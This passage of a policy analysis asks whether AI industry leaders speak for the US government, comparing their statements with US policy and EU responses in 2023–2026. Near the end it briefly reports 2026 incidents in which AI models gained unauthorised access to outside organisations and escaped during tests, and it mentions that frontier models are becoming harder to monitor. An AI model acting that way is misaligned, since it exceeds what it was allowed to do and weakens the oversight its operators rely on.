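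A third study tested the worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 US government consultations about AI and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. For comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups 2.3 times as many. Trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, with far more legal and government material, which suggests that companies leave some of the formal argument to them.

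The result counts against capture through written comments, but it does not cover private meetings, where a company can present evidence that nobody else sees. The number of citations is also a poor measure of their influence, because a company may persuade an agency with a single claim about its own systems that outsiders cannot check.

The comparison with OpenAI's paper traces one company's request through successive drafts of a rule, which none of the three studies does. Making the same comparison for many companies, including those whose requests failed, would be a better test of regulatory capture.

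### From industry to public office

Several people from the technology industry have worked in or for the second Trump administration.

| Person | Industry background | Public role | Kind of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Head of Tesla, SpaceX and xAI | Senior adviser to the president, January to May 2025; public face of the cost-cutting team DOGE | Formally advisory |
| David Sacks | Venture capitalist, co-founder of Craft Ventures | White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025; had left the post by May 2026 | Advisory |
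| Sriram Krishnan | Partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Senior White House policy adviser on AI, named in December 2024 | Advisory |
| Michael Kratsios | Managing director at Scale AI | Director of the White House science and technology office since March 2025 | Confirmed by the Senate; coordinates policy but does not regulate companies |
| Jacob Helberg | Adviser to the head of Palantir | Under secretary of state for economic affairs since October 2025 | Confirmed by the Senate; conducts economic diplomacy |

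People moved between industry and government under President Biden as well as under Trump. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024.

Musk and Sacks were "special government employees", a status that lets people work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their outside jobs. Conflict-of-interest law bars these employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, but the government can grant waivers. The White House gave Sacks waivers in 2025 for his work on cryptocurrency and AI. Birhane and colleagues found ten prominent cases of movement between industry and government in the US, Britain and France. In four of them, officials still owned part of a company while in office.

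Someone who moves from industry into government holds public authority only while in office, and only within the powers of that office. Helberg can negotiate Pax Silica for the United States because he is an under secretary of state, and his earlier work for Palantir gives him no additional authority. An adviser can persuade the president but cannot decide for him.

Formal titles can understate an adviser's power. In February 2025 a White House official told a court that Musk had no authority to make government decisions himself. The next month a federal judge found that he had probably exercised such authority in closing the US foreign aid agency, although an appeals court put the ruling on hold. Musk's position was much clearer in September 2026, when he signed the accord on frontier models as the head of xAI and could make promises only for his company.

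### What the companies say in reply

Companies argue that governments need their knowledge. OpenAI told TIME that it had written the 2022 paper at the request of EU policymakers. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical knowledge. OpenAI's concern about safety updates illustrates this. A developer that changes its model every few weeks can see that repeated assessments might delay an urgent fix, but someone drafting a law for products that rarely change could easily miss the problem.

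Companies often mix useful information with self-interested arguments when they advise policymakers. One of the congressional interviewees described a hearing at which former officials, then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, combined helpful expertise with points that suited their employer. Newer forms of cooperation raise the same problem. OpenAI says in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* that it has worked with EU and national cybersecurity agencies since May 2026 to give them its most advanced cyber models. The agencies gain tools and knowledge they could not easily get elsewhere, but they also come to depend on a company that the AI Office supervises.

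Companies also point out that they do not all want the same thing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules that would keep out competitors. It adds that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies may lobby an AI regulator too, because AI threatens their incomes.

AI developers split over the EU's Code of Practice, and they also disagree about AI regulation in the US. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025 and gave $20 million in February 2026 to a political group that supports AI safeguards. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have backed a rival committee that favours lighter regulation.

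These disagreements are useful to officials who lack their own technical staff. If a developer tells the AI Office that a test is impossible, the office can ask a competitor that already runs it.

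## Whether industry leaders speak for the US government

Industry leaders do not speak for the US government unless it appoints them to. They can still tell Europeans something about American policy because some of them help shape it, but they have often publicly called for things that conflict with it. In September 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, cited company heads who wanted to slow AI development, two days after President Trump called their warnings a hoax.

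### Authority, prediction and influence

The claim that an industry leader speaks for the US government can mean that the leader has authority to state its position, predicts that position well, or helps to form it. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a lobbyist may change a decision without having the authority to announce it, and a good journalist may predict decisions they had no part in.

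Authority to speak for the US government is mostly a matter of law. The president represents the US abroad, and the secretary of state and other officials act on his behalf. A State Department procedure called Circular 175 requires officials to get permission before they negotiate or sign an international agreement. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty made by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the country later confirms it. The US has not ratified the convention but accepts much of it as customary law. A letter of appointment or a later confirmation would therefore be evidence of authority, but closeness to the president would not. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk sat on either side of Trump at the White House lunch of 29 September 2026, but the two executives could still make promises only for their companies.

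The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for US citizens without their government's permission to deal with a foreign government in order to influence it in a dispute with the US. Prosecutors have brought charges only twice, in 1803 and 1852, and won no convictions, so the act does little to stop company heads from discussing American policy in Brussels.

Only dated forecasts that are specific enough to turn out wrong can show whether leaders predict policy well. Leaders make few of these in public, since most of their statements about policy describe what they want. They probably predict best when a decision concerns their own company and officials have already told them the answer. In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the US government had assured it of licences to sell its H20 chip in China again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change the next day. But companies can misjudge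 decisions about their own products. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days before the government barred foreigners from using them, and is unlikely to have done so if it expected the order.

An industry leader's influence on a government decision is harder to establish. The leader's request should come before the decision, and the decision should contain something that few others had asked for. Mark Zuckerberg's remark that industry leaders drafted the September 2026 accord is direct evidence of influence on that text. Lobbying and job moves between companies and government make influence more likely in general, but they cannot show who caused a particular decision.

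### The extinction statement in Strasbourg, 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and hundreds of researchers. Von der Leyen (2023) read the sentence to the European Parliament on 13 September, in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, as a warning about "very real threats".

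She accurately attributed it to "leading AI developers, academics and experts" and did not suggest that it was American policy. Later in the speech she came closer to treating the industry's position as the government's. She said that an open dialogue with AI developers was already happening in the United States, where seven companies had agreed to voluntary rules, and that she wanted to combine this with European work into minimum global standards. The White House had arranged those commitments, so her example had official backing. But only the companies had made promises, and a global standard would have needed the government's commitment too.

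The statement was fairly close to the Biden administration's view. Seven weeks after the speech, Biden's executive order listed models that escape human control among the dangers developers had to report on. For Europeans in 2023, the signatories were therefore a roughly accurate guide to the US government's concern, though the order did not mention extinction.

### The slowdown calls of September 2026

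Three years later, inferring US policy from executives' statements would have been misleading. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower improvement of AI capabilities. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports his warning that within six to twelve months AI could coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with China. Altman and Musk agreed the same day, and Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also expressed support.

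The leaders could carry out part of this themselves. Anthropic gave outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026), and Altman said he would not take OpenAI public before 2027 because of safety concerns. Other parts required the government. Amodei wanted the labs to ask Washington for an antitrust exemption, since competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law.

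Trump responded within a day. "We're leading China in AI," he told reporters in Ireland, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins" (NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026)). He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. The next day he telephoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the warnings "a hoax". CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* quotes him as writing that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

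Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also opposed a moratorium. He thought the US would lose the race to China if Congress held an emergency session to regulate AI, and he wanted the companies to lead on safety. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also doubted their motives, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their products could expose them to huge liability claims.

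Sacks was right that the head of a lab can slow down that lab, but he did not address Amodei's stated reason for wanting coordination, which is that a company that slows down alone may fall behind. His reply still shows the limits of an industry leader's authority. Amodei could open Anthropic to evaluators the same day, but he could not exempt anyone from antitrust law.

Some of the administration's actions resemble what the leaders had asked for. The accord Trump signed with them on 29 September provides for independent outside auditors on a voluntary basis, which is similar to Amodei's request for outside evaluators inside the labs. Rugaber and colleagues reported that the US and China also agreed in late September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Amodei had wanted negotiations with China, but there is no sign that his essay led to the channel. Trump seemed unenthusiastic: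 "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." On the day of the accord, he also promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and government power to block risky training. No such law had passed by early December.

### Von der Leyen's speech of 16 September 2026

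Von der Leyen gave her next major speech on AI four days after Amodei's first essay. She told the European Parliament that the heads of the most advanced companies wanted to "slow down on the self-recursive models", meaning models that help build better ones. She added, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) is the source of both quotations.

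Von der Leyen also announced a plan to gather the main frontier labs and discuss how Europe can support "ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (European Commission, *State of the Union 2026*, 2026). She gave no date and did not say which companies she would invite, according to Stanciuc's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown* (2026), which traces the phrase "pace the frontier" to Amodei.

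Von der Leyen treats company heads as expert witnesses, which is reasonable up to a point. They know more about their unreleased models than any official, and a warning that could reduce their sales deserves attention. But they disagreed with each other. The day before the speech, Zuckerberg had written that competition already gives labs a reason to build safely, and Huang thought the risks were overblown. Von der Leyen mentioned neither, and a politician who cites "the CEOs" can choose the ones who support the policy.

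In her reported remarks, she did not claim that these company heads spoke for Washington. She named Canada and the United Kingdom as partners for work on model evaluation and early warning but left out the US, which suggests that she did not expect the American government to follow its companies. Her audience could easily miss the difference between the companies and the government, because a meeting of the main frontier labs in Brussels would look much like a meeting with America. The labs could offer her early access to models or better incident reports, but not a change in US law or a guarantee that an American export order would not cut Europe off again.

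### Objections to the speech

Cori Crider, who heads the Future of Tech Institute, told Soares and Jahangir that she disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry" to loosen Europe's digital rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, welcomed von der Leyen's directness about the risks. He thought Brussels still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems and a plan for what to do if nobody can show that a system is under human control.

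Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface saw the invitation to the labs as a sign that Europe wants a role in governing frontier AI. She cautioned that Europe needs enough technical expertise of its own, because expertise at the frontier builds on itself. Reactions in Parliament were mixed, and sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are based outside Europe (Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026)).

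In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but pointed out that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, was winning that race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

Crider objects mostly to the language, which can be correct even if it is borrowed. Amodei's commercial interest is also less clear than Karpf implies, since a slowdown could protect Anthropic's lead or give competitors time to catch up. Lemke's point matters more in practice. If the AI Office could test the newest models itself, von der Leyen would not have to rely on developers' claims about whether they are dangerous or safe.

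### The licensing call and the 2025 AI plan

Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023 is the best-known case of an industry leader asking for regulation that was never adopted. He proposed a licensing agency, audits by independent experts, and safety standards, which could include tests of whether a model can copy itself. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying at the same hearing, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for specific uses of AI, so Altman's view could not be taken as the American position.

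Congress created no licensing agency. Biden's order only required reports, and Trump's order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing. Altman had already changed his position by May 2025, four months into Trump's second term, when he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead. He may have changed his mind for other reasons, such as stronger Chinese competition. But the timing is also consistent with a company adjusting to the government in power, in which case his statements are a better guide to current politics than to future policy.

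Industry leaders had more success with the AI plan that Trump released in July 2025. The White House had asked for public comments that February and received more than 10,000. OpenAI wanted the federal government to override state AI laws, and complained that state legislatures had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. In return, it proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the government. It also asked for a clear right to train models on copyrighted works. Google also supported overriding state AI laws. Anthropic asked the government to test models for national security risks and to tighten export controls on chips, including Nvidia's H20.

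The plan told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds, which was much weaker than preempting state laws. The Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump's order against state laws followed in December 2025. The order is closer to what OpenAI and Google wanted, but many Republicans and investors wanted the same thing, so the match does not show that either company caused it.

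With so many comments, almost any plan would have matched some company's wishes. The companies also disagreed about Nvidia's H20 chip, which Anthropic wanted the US to stop selling to China and Nvidia wanted to keep selling there. The government restricted exports of the chip to China in April 2025 and allowed sales again in July, so each company could have claimed to represent American policy at some point that year.

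### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 government leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree on a declaration about advanced AI. Five days earlier, his digital minister had announced that the US had blocked a French plan for a G7 working group on the same subject. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared standards and tools. It also calls for quick progress on transparency, incident reporting and verification.

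Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral, signed the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Six countries also signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, but the US did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the declaration is too weak. The companies promised outside testing and ways to shut down their models but agreed on no common limits on risk.

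Three of America's best-known AI companies signed the declaration, but the US government refused to. Altman and Amodei held no public office, and although Bessent joined the talks as a member of Trump's cabinet, his presence did not commit the US to anything. The declaration is not binding on its signatories, so legal risk probably had little to do with the US refusal, which fits Trump's wider opposition to international rules on AI.

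### Statements compared with policy

The table sets what industry leaders wanted beside what the US government did.

| Date | What industry leaders wanted or did | What the US government did | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman: license the most powerful models | No licensing law; the order of June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing | Mismatch |
| March 2025 | OpenAI and Google: override state AI laws | Tied some funding to state rules, then issued an order against state laws; Congress has not overridden them | Match with the White House, mismatch with Congress |
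| March 2025 | OpenAI: protect training on copyrighted works | Left it out of the plan; Trump supported the idea in a speech | Match in words only |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: test models for security risks | Gave the job to CAISI, the federal testing centre | Match |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: restrict sales of the H20 chip to China | Restricted them in April 2025, allowed them again in July | Match for three months |
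| September 2026 | Amodei, Altman, Musk and others: slow down | Trump refused | Mismatch |
| September 2026 | Zuckerberg and Huang: no need to slow down | Trump took the same view | Match |
| September 2026 | Amodei: outside evaluators inside the labs | Trump signed a voluntary accord that includes outside auditors | Partial match |
| November 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call | Took part but did not sign | Mismatch |

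These cases cannot show how often industry leaders are right about US policy, because they were chosen for the attention they attracted, and a leader who contradicts the president attracts more attention than one who agrees with him. A fair count would collect every policy statement by a fixed group of leaders over a fixed period before checking what the government did. It would also compare the leaders' accuracy with that of a simple forecast. For example, someone with no contacts in the industry who predicted every year since 2021 that Congress would pass no general AI law would have been right each time.

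Industry leaders mostly got what they wanted when they asked the Trump administration for fewer rules or for government services such as testing, and mostly failed when they asked for binding limits. A European official could infer that what a leader asks for matters more than how famous the leader is, though nine cases are too few to be confident.

### When a company has to answer for itself

A company is a much better source on its own conduct, especially if the law punishes false answers. In August 2026 the Commission used its new powers under the AI Act for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A developer that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request risks a fine.

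The Commission soon turned to the summer's hacking incidents, in which OpenAI breached Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had published accounts of the incidents. The AI Office found the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

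In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what each company had changed in response, as Uuk reported in his newsletter. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions concern facts about the companies' own systems, so neither company needs authority from Washington to answer them.

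Legal experts doubt that the AI Act covers the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks. On 6 December the Commission was still examining OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies, and formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

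The threat of fines does not guarantee that companies answer truthfully. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warned that the heaviest duties on frontier models depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. This is possible at least in principle, whereas nobody can check a company head's prediction of what a president will do until the president acts.

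### Whom the public trusts to regulate AI

Surveys can help gauge whether citing industry leaders is likely to persuade voters, though they cannot determine who has authority. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 82% of American voters said they did not trust the heads of technology companies to regulate AI. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, commissioned the poll, so its wording may be biased.

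The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that does not campaign on the issue, found similar doubts in a survey of US adults in August 2024. Of those surveyed, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The questions differ too much for the three-point gap to mean much. Americans seem to distrust both companies and the government, which helps to explain why a company head and a president can each claim public support against the other.

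A Pew survey of 25 countries in early 2025 found that, in the median country, 53% of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the US and 27% for China. In the United States, 44% of adults trusted their own country to do it and 47% did not. Von der Leyen may therefore have weakened her case by relying on company heads, since people in many countries already trusted the EU more than the US. All these surveys predate the incidents and the export ban of 2026, which could have changed opinions in either direction.

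### A short test for lawmakers

A lawmaker who hears that "the Americans" want something, on the word of an industry leader, can ask five questions.

1. Does the speaker hold a public office or a written mandate from the US government? If not, the statement is a company's view.
2. Is it a wish, a forecast or a report of a decision? For a decision, there should be an order, a letter or an official who confirms it.
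3. What have the president and the responsible department said about the subject in the past month?
4. Which other industry leaders disagree, and what would each of them gain?
5. What can the speaker's own company do without the government, and will it put that in writing?

If the head of an American lab tells a parliamentary committee in January 2027 that Washington is ready for compulsory safety audits, the committee should not write its law on the assumption that the US will follow. The speaker holds no government office and is expressing a hope. The September 2026 accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn its audits into law over time, and Trump still opposes binding limits. The committee can ask the company to send its latest audit to the AI Office before the next hearing.
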